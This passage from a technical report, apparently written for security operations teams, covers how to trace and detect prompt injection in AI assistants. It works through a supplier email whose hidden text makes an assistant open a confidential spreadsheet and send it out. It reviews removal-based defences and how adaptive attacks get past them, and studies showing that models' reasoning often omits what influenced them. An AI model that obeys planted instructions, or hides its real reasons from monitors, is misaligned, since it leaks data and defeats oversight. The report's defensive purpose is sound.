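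Chen and colleagues suggest recording hashes instead of raw content to limit personal data. This protects employees, but it also removes the hidden paragraph from the record, so a company that does this depends on the originals still being available.

Another compromise is to keep the text only for risky requests, such as those in which the assistant read outside content and then used a tool that can send or change something. If 5% of requests met that test, the text would take 0.4 GB a day, and most conversations would leave no text in the security store. This test would miss EchoLeak, in which the assistant used no such tool and the data left through an image in its answer, so the rule would also have to cover answers with outside links or images. It would still miss an email whose only effect was a slanted summary.

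Short retention periods can also make an attack harder to trace, because an attacker's text can sit in an assistant's memory for months before it does harm. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days could find a malicious memory and be unable to tell which email it came from. Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the original conversation for as long as anything from it remains in memory. Deleting the memory along with the conversation would also avoid the problem, but the assistant would then forget useful information too.

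### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to ensure that the systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the systems.

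An assistant that summarises supplier emails would normally fall outside these rules. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The rules would therefore probably cover the recruiter's system in David C's example, which read a CV with hidden text. A company that repurposed a general-purpose assistant for this use could itself legally become the provider. The list also includes AI that monitors and evaluates employees' performance, so a tool that rated staff from their assistant traces could be high-risk too.

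None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

A log could comply with the Act and still be of little use against prompt injection. Driouich and colleagues check compliance by looking for a system ID, a time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's ID and any risk flags. The Act is less specific. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and otherwise requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. A recruitment system could log a CV's number and the candidate's score, and nobody could tell from the log whether the CV had contained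 a hidden instruction.

Companies that build on someone else's model may also struggle to get the information they need. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through the Act's requirements with developers and compliance staff at a bank. They point out that the provider of the finished recruitment system is responsible for complying, even though the model's supplier holds some of the technical details. A recruitment company's contract should therefore specify which model version it uses, what the supplier logs and how long the supplier keeps those logs. If the company relied on OpenAI's compliance logs, for example, it would need its own copies, because OpenAI keeps them for 30 days and the Act requires at least six months.

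## Measuring which text influenced an action

Even a complete trace of the supplier request would not show how much the hidden paragraph, the genuine supplier's query and the employee's own prompt each contributed to the call for the spreadsheet. An investigator can estimate this by rerunning the model with one of the three removed and checking whether it still makes the call. This takes many runs, and most customers of a hosted assistant do not have the access it requires.

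### Why no log contains a weight for each passage

Most language models process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head calculates how much to draw from every earlier token when working on the current one. Take a model with 60 layers and 64 heads in each, reading a context of 20,000 tokens (illustrative figures). For every token it writes, it produces

60 × 64 × 20,000 = 76.8 million attention values,

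or more than 2 billion for a 30-token call to open a file. Other parts of each layer then transform what the heads have drawn. At no point does the model calculate a single weight for the payment reminder that software could copy into a log.

Attention values would not establish which text influenced an action, even if a vendor recorded them all. A high value means that an attention head drew heavily on a token, but later layers may make little use of that information. Information also moves between positions as it passes through the layers, so a head that draws on the first word of the next email may be picking up information from the hidden paragraph just before it. A model trained to disregard embedded instructions has to recognise them first, so it could attend closely to the hidden paragraph without following it.

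*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who use hosted models such as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 cannot inspect the models' attention or other internal values, so they have to work from inputs and outputs. It also advises against asking the agent why it acted, because a manipulated model may invent a justification.

### Influence by removal

With only inputs and outputs, an investigator can still compare the model's behaviour with and without a passage *s*:

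I(s) = P(action | context) − P(action | context without s)

Here I stands for influence, although earlier it stood for mutual information. A value near 1 means the model almost always takes the action with the passage and almost never without it. A value near 0 means removing the passage makes little difference, and a negative value means the passage made the action less likely.

Suppose the investigator has the exact context of the first model run, which ended with the call to open "Supplier accounts.xlsx". She runs the model on it 20 times, and it calls for the file in 18 of them. She then deletes the payment reminder and runs the model another 20 times, and it calls for the file once. So

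I = 18/20 − 1/20 = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

Twenty runs is a small sample. The usual formula gives a rough 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 20) ≈ 0.16,

so the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.01. The upper end is impossible, which is a sign that the formula is crude for samples this small. Newcombe's method, which suits them better, gives about 0.58 to 0.93. Either way, the email clearly had a large effect.

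These figures describe how the model tends to behave, but the investigator wants to know what happened on one particular morning. In 20 runs, she would expect one opening without the email and saw 18 with it, so about 17 of the 18 depended on the email. The opening in her case probably did too, but she can't be certain.

The result also depends on what she deletes. Deleting the whole email removes both the hidden paragraph and the visible payment reminder, and the reminder alone might be enough to make an assistant check the accounts. To test the hidden paragraph, she should delete only that paragraph.

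### What makes reruns difficult

The most obvious problem is the amount of computation required. To measure all twelve emails, the investigator needs 20 runs with the full context and 20 with each email missing, which is 260 runs. At 20,000 tokens each, that is 5.2 million tokens of input to explain a single file access. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. Each rerun also has to stop before the software carries out any tool call, or it will send data to the attacker again.

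She can't avoid the repetition by switching off the model's randomness. He and colleagues used the settings that should make a model give the same output every time, and still saw occasional differences between runs. They think this happens mainly because providers route requests to different machines or configurations.

If the vendor has replaced the model since the incident, the reruns measure how the new model responds to the email. The new model may have been trained to resist this kind of attack, so a measured influence of zero would be weak evidence that the email had no influence during the incident.

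Most Copilot customers could not run this test, because none of Microsoft's documented exports contains the full context. Microsoft could run it, and so could a company that built its own agent and kept complete traces.

Removing one passage at a time can also give the wrong answer when two passages can each cause the action alone. Suppose the genuine supplier's query about an outstanding balance would by itself lead the assistant to open the accounts. The counts might then look like this:

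| Context | Runs that called for the file |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 18 of 20 |
| Without the payment reminder | 17 of 20 |
| Without the genuine query | 18 of 20 |
| Without either | 1 of 20 |

The reminder's influence is now 0.05 and the query's is 0, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.85. An investigator who tested the emails one by one would conclude that neither mattered.

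The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging a passage's effect over every combination of the others. Removing the reminder lowers the probability by 0.05 when the query is present and by 0.85 when it is absent, so the reminder's Shapley value is 0.45. The query's is 0.40, and the two add up to 0.85. But twelve emails have 66 pairs and 4,096 subsets, so in practice an investigator would have to sample the subsets.

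### CausalArmor, AttriGuard and AgentSentry

Three recent defences use removal or replay to decide whether to allow an agent's next action. Their developers tested all three on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent performs simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while some of the text it retrieves contains planted instructions.

The closest to the formula above comes from Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*. When the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message or writing a file, CausalArmor removes the user's request and then each tool result in turn, and calculates

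Δ(s) = ln P(call | context) − ln P(call | context without s).

With the probabilities from the supplier example, this would be ln 0.90 − ln 0.05, or about 2.9. The score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so rare actions can score highly. A passage that raised a call's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 would score 4.6, although its I(s) would be only about 0.01. CausalArmor also divides the score by the length of the agent's output, so that long outputs don't score higher just because they are long.

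CausalArmor avoids repeated sampling by using a model that gives the probability of a particular call directly. Hosted models generally don't offer this, so Kim and colleagues calculated the scores on a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B. If a tool result has more influence than the user's request, another model rewrites that result to remove instructions. CausalArmor then blanks out the agent's later reasoning, which may already contain the attacker's goal, and the agent chooses its action again.

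In Kim and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, CausalArmor held the attack success rate to 0.29%, averaged over models and attacks. The rate was 1.75% when the agent's reasoning was left in place. They also ran 115 retail tasks in which an attacking model could read the conversation and rewrite the product database. CausalArmor cut the attack success rate on these tasks from 88.9% to 3.7%, and the agent took 38% longer on tasks without an attack.

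Using a stand-in model is reasonable for a defence, which only needs to catch the attack. It is weaker as evidence in an investigation, because it measures the email's influence on Gemma, and a different model opened the spreadsheet. CausalArmor also removes only one tool result at a time, so an attacker might evade detection by spreading an instruction across several. Kim and colleagues found that it coped well with attacks split over several turns, and argue that instructions in ordinary language tend to concentrate their effect in one place. They suggest testing groups of passages in future work.

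AttriGuard weakens instructions in tool results instead of deleting the text, which keeps facts the agent may need, such as an account number. Before each tool call, it repeats the model run with the same history of actions but with the tool results rewritten. Data structures become plain sentences, and commands become reports, so "You should send the report" turns into "The text states that the report should be sent." If the model still makes the same call, or one that another model judges equivalent for the user's task, AttriGuard allows the original call. Otherwise, it blocks the call and directs the agent back to the user's task.

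In AgentDojo tests by He and colleagues, none of four standard attacks succeeded against any of four models protected by AttriGuard. Without a defence, the attacks had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 16.9% of the time on average. AttriGuard increased the average time per task under one of the attacks from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds.

They then let an automated attacker revise its text up to 200 times for each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama 3.3. In every success, the goal was to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker no longer needed a command. It could hint that the site had more detailed information, and looking things up was a plausible part of the user's task. The second step of the supplier attack, loading an outside web address, is similar.

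The third defence, *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), removes only the suspicious part of a tool result. To find it, AgentSentry replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the retrieved text contains instructions to the agent, and has the model quote them. It then restores the original request and runs the model with the quoted passage deleted. Comparing this run with one that keeps the passage gives I(s) from one run of each kind. A second comparison uses the fixed question, with and without the passage. Replays never carry out tool calls. AgentSentry also tracks its scores over three successive tool results, in case the influence builds up gradually.

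An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why influence has to be measured separately for each action. A calendar entry contained an instruction to forward the user's unread email to an attacker, and this instruction was in the agent's context for all three of its actions. The agent first looked up a contact and then created a calendar event, as the user had asked, and deleting the instruction changed neither action. Its third action was to read the unread email, which it no longer did when the instruction was deleted.

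None of the 949 attacks succeeded with any of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested, so the true success rate for attacks like these is probably below 0.4%. AgentSentry intervened wrongly on two to five of 97 harmless tasks and increased their running time from 17 to 38 seconds. It was less reliable when the attacker's text had to persist through a long series of steps or sit in the agent's memory, and 11 of 96 such attacks succeeded. In a separate test with attacks designed to evade it, two of 19 succeeded. Both successful attacks gave a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction to remove.

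Zhang and colleagues also tested the other two defences on their own models and attacks, and got worse results than the original papers report. Between 12% and 13% of attacks got past CausalArmor on average, and between 1.5% and 7.3% got past AttriGuard. Zhang and colleagues used different models and a different release of AgentDojo, and they were testing competitors to their own system. Their implementations may also have differed from the originals. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, found no released code for the part of CausalArmor they wanted to examine, so they rebuilt it from the paper. Against their version, 3.4% of attacks succeeded. A SOC should therefore treat the near-zero figures as results for particular tests, and test any such product on its own agents.

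### AttnTrace and PromptLocate

An investigator can also use attention values as clues. This takes less computation than deleting each passage and rerunning the model, because an ordinary run already produces the values. AttnTrace, which Ahad and colleagues describe as tracing outputs back to influential context, is one such method. But the investigator needs a model whose internals she can read. For a hosted assistant, she would have to run the same text through an open model, which has the same weakness as CausalArmor's stand-in. High attention does not establish that a passage caused an action, so she should use it to choose which passages to test by removal.

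Finding the injected text is a separate task, and *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for it. The tool starts from text already known to contain an attack, such as the full payment reminder, and works in three steps.

1. It splits the text into segments wherever the meaning shifts sharply from one word to the next.
2. It looks for segments containing instructions. A detector reads the first segment, then the first two together, and so on until it raises an alarm. PromptLocate sets aside the segment that triggered the alarm and repeats the search on the rest until the detector finds nothing.
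3. It looks for other material that belongs to the attack, such as data for the instruction to work on. It checks the segments that follow each instruction and picks out those that make the remaining text less predictable to a language model.

The detector is adapted from DataSentinel, which gives a language model the text under test and asks it to repeat a secret key. If the key is missing from the answer, something in the text has probably diverted the model. Jia and colleagues evaluated PromptLocate on eleven datasets with eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade it. They report that it located the injected text accurately and did much better than methods that score each segment by its influence on the answer.

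Scores from those influence methods were less useful for locating the injected text when the model did not carry out the injected task. PromptLocate could find the supplier's hidden paragraph even if the assistant had ignored it, so its result is not evidence that the paragraph had any effect. An investigator could use PromptLocate to decide which passage to delete, and then measure I(s) for that passage.

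| Method | What it does | What it returns | Access to a model's internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CausalArmor | Removes the request and each tool result in turn | An influence score for each | Token probabilities, from a stand-in model |
| AttriGuard | Repeats the run with tool results rewritten as neutral reports | Whether the call survives | None |
| AgentSentry | Repeats the run with suspicious passages deleted | Whether the call depends on them | None |
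| AttnTrace | Reads attention values | Passages that may have been influential | Attention values |
| PromptLocate | Searches suspect text for an injected prompt | The injected passage | None for the assistant's own model |

### Influence is not authority

Suppose the finance manager keeps a month-end checklist, and the employee asks the assistant to work through it. One item is to open "Supplier accounts.xlsx". The assistant opens the file in 18 of 20 reruns with the checklist in the context, and in 1 of 20 without it. The checklist's influence is 0.85, the same as the payment reminder's, but this time the employee has told the assistant to follow the document. An alert for any document with an influence above 0.5 would fire in both cases.

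Ahad and colleagues tested how much this matters with 24 constructed cases. In one, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. If the user gives Alice's account number, most of the support for the transfer comes from the request. If the agent has to look the number up with a banking tool, the tool's result becomes influential because the agent can't make the transfer without it, even though the user still chose Alice. Each case had a pair of versions like this, with the same permission, action and effect, that differed only in the source of one necessary value. The researchers also scored an unauthorised version, such as a transfer to Mallory.

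A reconstruction of CausalArmor's score was used to compare the user's influence on an action with that of untrusted text. The lower the score, the more the action looks like an attack.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average change in score when the value moves from the user to a tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average difference when the action is unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |
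| Cases where an authorised action went from allowed to flagged at CausalArmor's default threshold | 20 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Unauthorised actions caught by a threshold that flags no authorised ones | 12 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Unauthorised actions looked worse on average, so the score does contain some information about attacks. But moving a value to a legitimate tool changed the score about twice as much as changing the recipient to someone the user had not chosen. In all 24 cases, and with both models, the harmless move made the action look more like an attack. No threshold cleanly separated authorised from unauthorised actions.

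The researchers made the cases for this purpose, so they don't show how often a real company would see such false alarms. The researchers also supplied the unauthorised actions, whereas a real attacker would have to persuade the model to choose them. But two other results suggest that false alarms are common. In a smaller check, the reconstructed CausalArmor intervened in 18 of 26 harmless decisions. When Zhang and colleagues tested CausalArmor, it intervened on 45% to 66% of harmless tasks.

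CausalArmor intervenes in more than half of the agent's legitimate risky actions, which is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that it leaves ordinary work largely unaffected. When it intervenes, it rewrites some text and the agent tries again, which takes a couple of seconds and often does no harm. If a SOC turned each intervention into an alert, an analyst would have to look at all of those actions.

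Comparing replays instead of scores did not solve the problem. Ahad and colleagues put authorised and unauthorised actions through AttriGuard 240 times each. It blocked 47% of the authorised actions and 36% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Unauthorised actions were more likely to match the replay exactly, and AttriGuard lets exact matches through without further review. Among the actions it did review further, it blocked unauthorised ones more often than authorised ones.

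AgentWatcher, another defence, finds the text that influenced an action and then uses a model to judge that text against written rules. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and four of 24 authorised ones. When the text conflicted with the user's request, it flagged all 48 actions, including those the user had asked for. Such a conflict is a good reason to suspect the text, but it does not invalidate the user's instruction.

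These defences can still help. In live runs on 14 tasks with conflicting text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in two of 70 with it. However, in nine of the runs with AttriGuard, it blocked an action the user had authorised, and the agent never achieved what the user wanted.

Ahad and colleagues propose that a guardrail should use influence as evidence but check authority separately. The guardrail would compare the proposed action with what the user authorised, including the recipient and the intended effect, regardless of where the details came from. They also recommend following a task to its end and recording whether the authorised effect occurred, because neither a block nor a completed task establishes whether it did.

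For the supplier request, a trace already contains much of what this check needs. The employee's prompt did not tell the assistant to follow instructions in the emails. In the checklist case, the prompt does permit this, so she would expect to see the same influence of 0.85.

Letting an agent follow a document can still be dangerous if outsiders can edit the document. He et al. give the example of a user who tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file. An attacker who can edit the file only has to add an item. They excluded such cases from their tests because the user has authorised whatever the file contains, and measuring the file's influence can't reveal tampering. If a supplier could edit the finance team's checklist, the investigator would need the file's version history to find out who added the line about the accounts.

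## Whether the model's stated reasoning shows what influenced it

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. An analyst could read that text in a minute or two, which is faster than rerunning a request dozens of times to find out why an assistant opened a file. But the written reasoning can leave out something that affected the action, and most customers can get only a summary of it. Even if the model wrote that it was opening "Supplier accounts.xlsx" because of an instruction in an email, something else may also have influenced it.

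### Reasoning traces, summaries and later explanations

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model generates before its answer or between tool calls. It is different from the trace of a whole request. The model generates its next action from this text, among other things, so the text can affect what it does. For the supplier request, the reasoning trace might include "The payment reminder asks for a check of the supplier accounts, so I'll open that file first." But the model also does a lot of computation that it never puts into words. Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it accurately reports what affected the output.

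A summary is the provider's shortened version of the reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a different model writes the summaries and preserves the key ideas. A summary could easily omit a brief mention of one email among twelve.

An explanation requested afterwards is weaker evidence than either. If the analyst asks the assistant why it opened the spreadsheet, the model generates a new answer from whatever is then in its context, which may not include its original reasoning. OpenAI says that its models released before GPT-5.6 do not, by default, receive their reasoning from earlier turns. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI also removes stored reasoning if the new request carries a different user identifier, as it might if the analyst asked from her own account.

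### What customers can obtain

Companies that build their own assistants usually reach a hosted model through the provider's API, the interface their software uses to send requests to the model. The table shows what they can get from the API. Google's entry applies to its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models.

| Provider | Full reasoning trace | Summary | Encrypted copy of the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
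| Anthropic | No | Yes, but off by default on newer models | Yes |
| OpenAI, hosted models | No | If requested; some models may require the organisation to verify itself | Yes |
| Google | No | If requested | Yes |

The encrypted copy of a model's reasoning lets the model continue that reasoning in a later request without showing it to the customer. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains that the provider sends the encrypted text to the customer's application, which is supposed to send it back unread. Google calls its version a thought signature. A company could keep these copies in its logs, but it would need the provider's help to read them.

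Some customers used to be able to ask for the full reasoning from Claude 4 models. An older Anthropic guide, *Extended thinking*, told customers to contact the sales team in the rare cases where they needed it. AWS's *Extended thinking* referred customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud to their account team. According to Anthropic's current guide, no display setting returns the full reasoning. Asking Claude to include its reasoning in the answer may also fail, because several newer models can refuse such requests.

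A reasoning summary may be missing even when the customer has requested one. In a 2025 forum post, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a developer reported getting no summary in more than 90% of responses from OpenAI's o3, despite asking for a detailed one. An empty summary field is therefore not evidence that the model did no reasoning, or that its reasoning left out the email.

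The main exception is open-weight models, which a company can download and run itself, with access to their full reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the surrounding software should drop old reasoning from the context after the model has given its final answer, so a company that wants it as evidence has to save it separately.

Companies that buy a finished assistant generally have less control than companies that build their own. The vendors' documented exports leave out the model's reasoning, so a SOC will usually have only the assistant's answer and actions.

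### Experiments with hints

Researchers can test whether reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The best-known such test is Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from two public benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time.

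Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced by the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the reasoning and judged whether it relied on the hint. This is similar to measuring influence by removal, but with only one run per question for each hint and one without.

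Of 10,276 answers influenced by a hint, 69.7% came with reasoning that acknowledged it. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not predict this rate well. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

The type of hint also mattered. Young checked the results with a second method, which searched the reasoning for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only changed the order of the answers.

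| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
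| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. The keyword search counted any reference to it, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. An analyst looking at the supplier request also has to distinguish a mention from an influence. The employee asked for a summary of twelve emails, so the reasoning will probably mention the payment reminder whether or not it led the assistant to open the spreadsheet.

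DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the figure in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Some cases counted as unacknowledged influence may also have involved no influence, because a model can change its answer between two runs by chance. These percentages are therefore too uncertain to use as error rates for a particular assistant.

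In a rougher comparison based only on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised, but the prompt asked for exactly one answer to a multiple-choice question, so a short, unexplained reply is not surprising. Either way, a SOC that has only the assistant's answer lacks the text most likely to mention the influence.

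Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard benchmarks. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified each with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

### How far a hint resembles an embedded instruction

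A hint and an embedded instruction are both text in the context that can change a model's output, and the model can follow either without mentioning it. Some hints also resemble particular attacks. For example, the hint that makes a false claim about an earlier conversation is similar to a false memory planted in an assistant. Models acknowledged this hint least often in Young's main results.

But the hints were in the user's own prompt, whereas the supplier's paragraph reaches the model inside an email, which it may have been trained to treat with suspicion. A hint also affects one choice among four answers, while an embedded instruction may cause a series of tool calls. These differences could make a model more likely to mention the instruction, for example because it detects an attempt to direct it.

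An attacker, however, can choose wording that the model is less likely to mention in its reasoning. EchoLeak's email told Copilot not to cite it as a source, and a similar instruction might keep an email out of the reasoning too. Plausible wording may also help. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same pattern holds for emails, an openly malicious instruction would be easier to find in the reasoning than a polite suggestion to check the accounts.

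### When reasoning is useful for monitoring

A model's stated reasoning can help a security team even if it isn't completely faithful. Young credits Baker and colleagues with the argument that such reasoning can still be informative if it tends to reveal the behaviour a monitor is looking for. Researchers call this monitorability, meaning how well someone can identify relevant facts about a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

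In the supplier example, the first suspicious action is opening a spreadsheet that the employee is allowed to read. If the assistant's reasoning at that point already included a plan to load the outside address from the email, an analyst could see the change of goal before the web request. The reasoning could also help the analyst decide whether the hidden paragraph or the genuine supplier's query led the assistant to open the spreadsheet.

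Monitoring a model's stated reasoning has some support. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports OpenAI's claim that such monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. The article also describes a 2025 paper, whose co-authors include several OpenAI researchers, that called reasoning traces a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents.

Monitoring should work best when a task is too hard for the model to complete without writing out intermediate steps. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improved problem-solving without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results,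 and training on text from other models could improve models' control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

Recent releases fit that conclusion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. In November, the newsletter thezvi quoted OpenAI as reporting a further decline in monitorability on some tests (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

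The supplier attack may be one of these easier tasks. The model only has to find a file named in the email and copy a web address, which a capable model could probably do with little or no written reasoning. An attack that required the assistant to compare several documents and choose the most valuable data would probably leave more in the reasoning trace.

### What a mention or a silence is worth

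Let *a* be the probability that the reasoning gives the email as a reason for the action when the email did influence it, and *b* the probability that it does so when the email did not. Then

odds after a mention = odds before × *a* / *b*

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*).

Suppose the analyst starts with a 50% probability that the payment reminder influenced the assistant, and *b* is 0.05. The value of *b* is made up, because Young checked the reasoning only for influenced answers and so did not measure false mentions. The values of *a* come from the hint experiments.

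| Value of *a* | Probability of influence after a mention | After silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's study | 83% | 44% |
| 0.70, Young's overall rate | 93% | 24% |
| 0.90, Young's highest rate for a model | 95% | 10% |

In all three rows, a mention of the email is fairly strong evidence of influence if it appears in the reasoning as a reason for opening the spreadsheet. Listing the email among those to summarise does not count. If the assistant identifies the hidden paragraph as an attack in its reasoning and rejects it, that is evidence against influence, but the analyst should still check what the assistant did next.

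Reasoning that doesn't mention the email is harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends heavily on *a*. Nobody has measured *a* for the company's assistant, and an attacker may be able to lower it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, the lack of a mention reduces the probability only from 50% to 44%. If the analyst has only a summary, the lack of a mention is even weaker evidence, because the full reasoning may have mentioned the email.

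A reasoning trace that gives the payment reminder as a reason for opening the spreadsheet is evidence that the email influenced the assistant. The email may still have influenced the assistant if the trace never mentions the reminder. In that case, rerunning the request without the email would be a better test, if the company has the access to do it.

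## Raising an alert while the assistant is working

Reruns and reasoning traces help an analyst who already has a case open. For the SOC to learn of the supplier attack as it happens, software has to check the request automatically. The software can check the email's text on arrival, the assistant's actions as they accumulate, or each action just before it runs.

| Detection point | Input | Output | What reaches the SIEM | What the analyst sees |
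| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content classifier | Text of an email, file or web page | A score or verdict | The verdict and a reference to the item | A quarantined email or a flagged file |
| Sequence rule | Records of the assistant's actions | Match or no match | The action records, or only the alert if the rule runs elsewhere | The matching events in order |
| Request check | The user's request and the proposed action | Allow or block | An alert for each blocked action | The blocked action, the agent and the user |

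### Classifiers that read incoming content

In July 2026, Microsoft announced a classifier in Defender for Office 365 that looks for embedded instructions in email. It marks a detected message as "High Confidence Phish", lists "Prompt Injection Protection" as the detection technology, and automatically quarantines high-confidence threats. It is on by default for companies with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5. Microsoft later delayed the general release from early September to early October.

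*Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) explains that the classifier works before delivery because Microsoft Search indexes delivered mail, which Copilot can then retrieve. If the classifier caught the payment reminder, the employee's summary would cover only the other eleven emails. An analyst would find the reminder among ordinary phishing messages and could pick it out by the detection technology listed for it.

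Copilot's own classifier produces the XPIADetected flag. Microsoft says Copilot ignores embedded instructions once it detects them. Defender's ready-made alerts cover only attempts that involve a risky user, IP address or session. Microsoft describes these alerts as covering instructions in SharePoint files and does not mention email. The finance employee signed in normally, so her record might contain the flag without any alert reaching the SOC.

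The SOC can write its own rule that alerts on the flag. *The Microsoft Copilot Data Connector for Microsoft Sentinel* (Lowe, 2026) announced a preview connector that copies Copilot's audit records into Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* is a ready-made rule that searches the last hour of these records for flagged items and lists each item's type, location and kind of access.

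Companies with another SIEM can get the same audit metadata. Soto's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* shows how to load it into Splunk. To run rules on the text of prompts, a company first has to export the prompts through eDiscovery, and by then the assistant has long finished. One of Splunk's packaged Copilot detections uses sign-in records instead, so it would probably miss the supplier attack. Splunk lists business travel as one known cause of false alarms from this detection.

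### Rules over sequences of actions

A sequence rule can catch an attack whose wording got past the classifier. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a system that looks for departures from an agent's normal behaviour, and reports a trial during a technology company's internal attack exercise. The agent in the trial normally worked through five stages, with verification before the last. In one attack, planted text made the agent postpone verification until the end, which broke the usual order.

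This suits an agent that does the same job every time. An office assistant may summarise emails in one request and compare contracts in the next, so it has no single normal order. The SOC can instead define a dangerous combination of events, as in this rule for the supplier example:

```
WHEN the assistant connects to an outside address:
    collect every entry with the same trace_id

    IF a required field is missing:
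        report "cannot evaluate" and name the field
        stop

    READ = an item in the context
           with trust = "external"
    FILE = a file opened after READ entered the context
           with label = "Confidential" or higher
           and location outside request_scope
    SEND = a connection made after FILE was opened
           to a domain the company has not contacted
           in the past 90 days

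    IF READ, FILE and SEND all exist:
        raise a high-priority alert showing all three
```

The request_scope field lists the places the assistant needs to search to do what the user asked. For "Summarise this week's supplier emails", that is only the mailbox. Comparing the words in the request with the spreadsheet's name would not work here, because both contain "supplier". Software should set the scope from the user's prompt alone, before any email enters the context, so that an outsider's text cannot widen it.

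| Field | What happens if it is absent |
| --- | --- |
| trace_id | The SIEM has to match events by account and time, which mixes in the employee's own browsing |
| Time of each entry | The SIEM cannot tell whether the assistant read the email before it opened the file |
| trust | The SIEM cannot separate the supplier's email from a colleague's |
| label | The rule cannot recognise a sensitive file |
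| request_scope | If the SOC drops this condition, ordinary work with confidential files can match |
| Outside address | The rule cannot check the destination |
| Earlier contacts | The SIEM cannot tell a new domain from a familiar one |

In many query languages, a comparison with a missing value does not match. Without the "cannot evaluate" result, a log with no trust labels would produce no alerts, and the SOC could mistake this for an absence of attacks.

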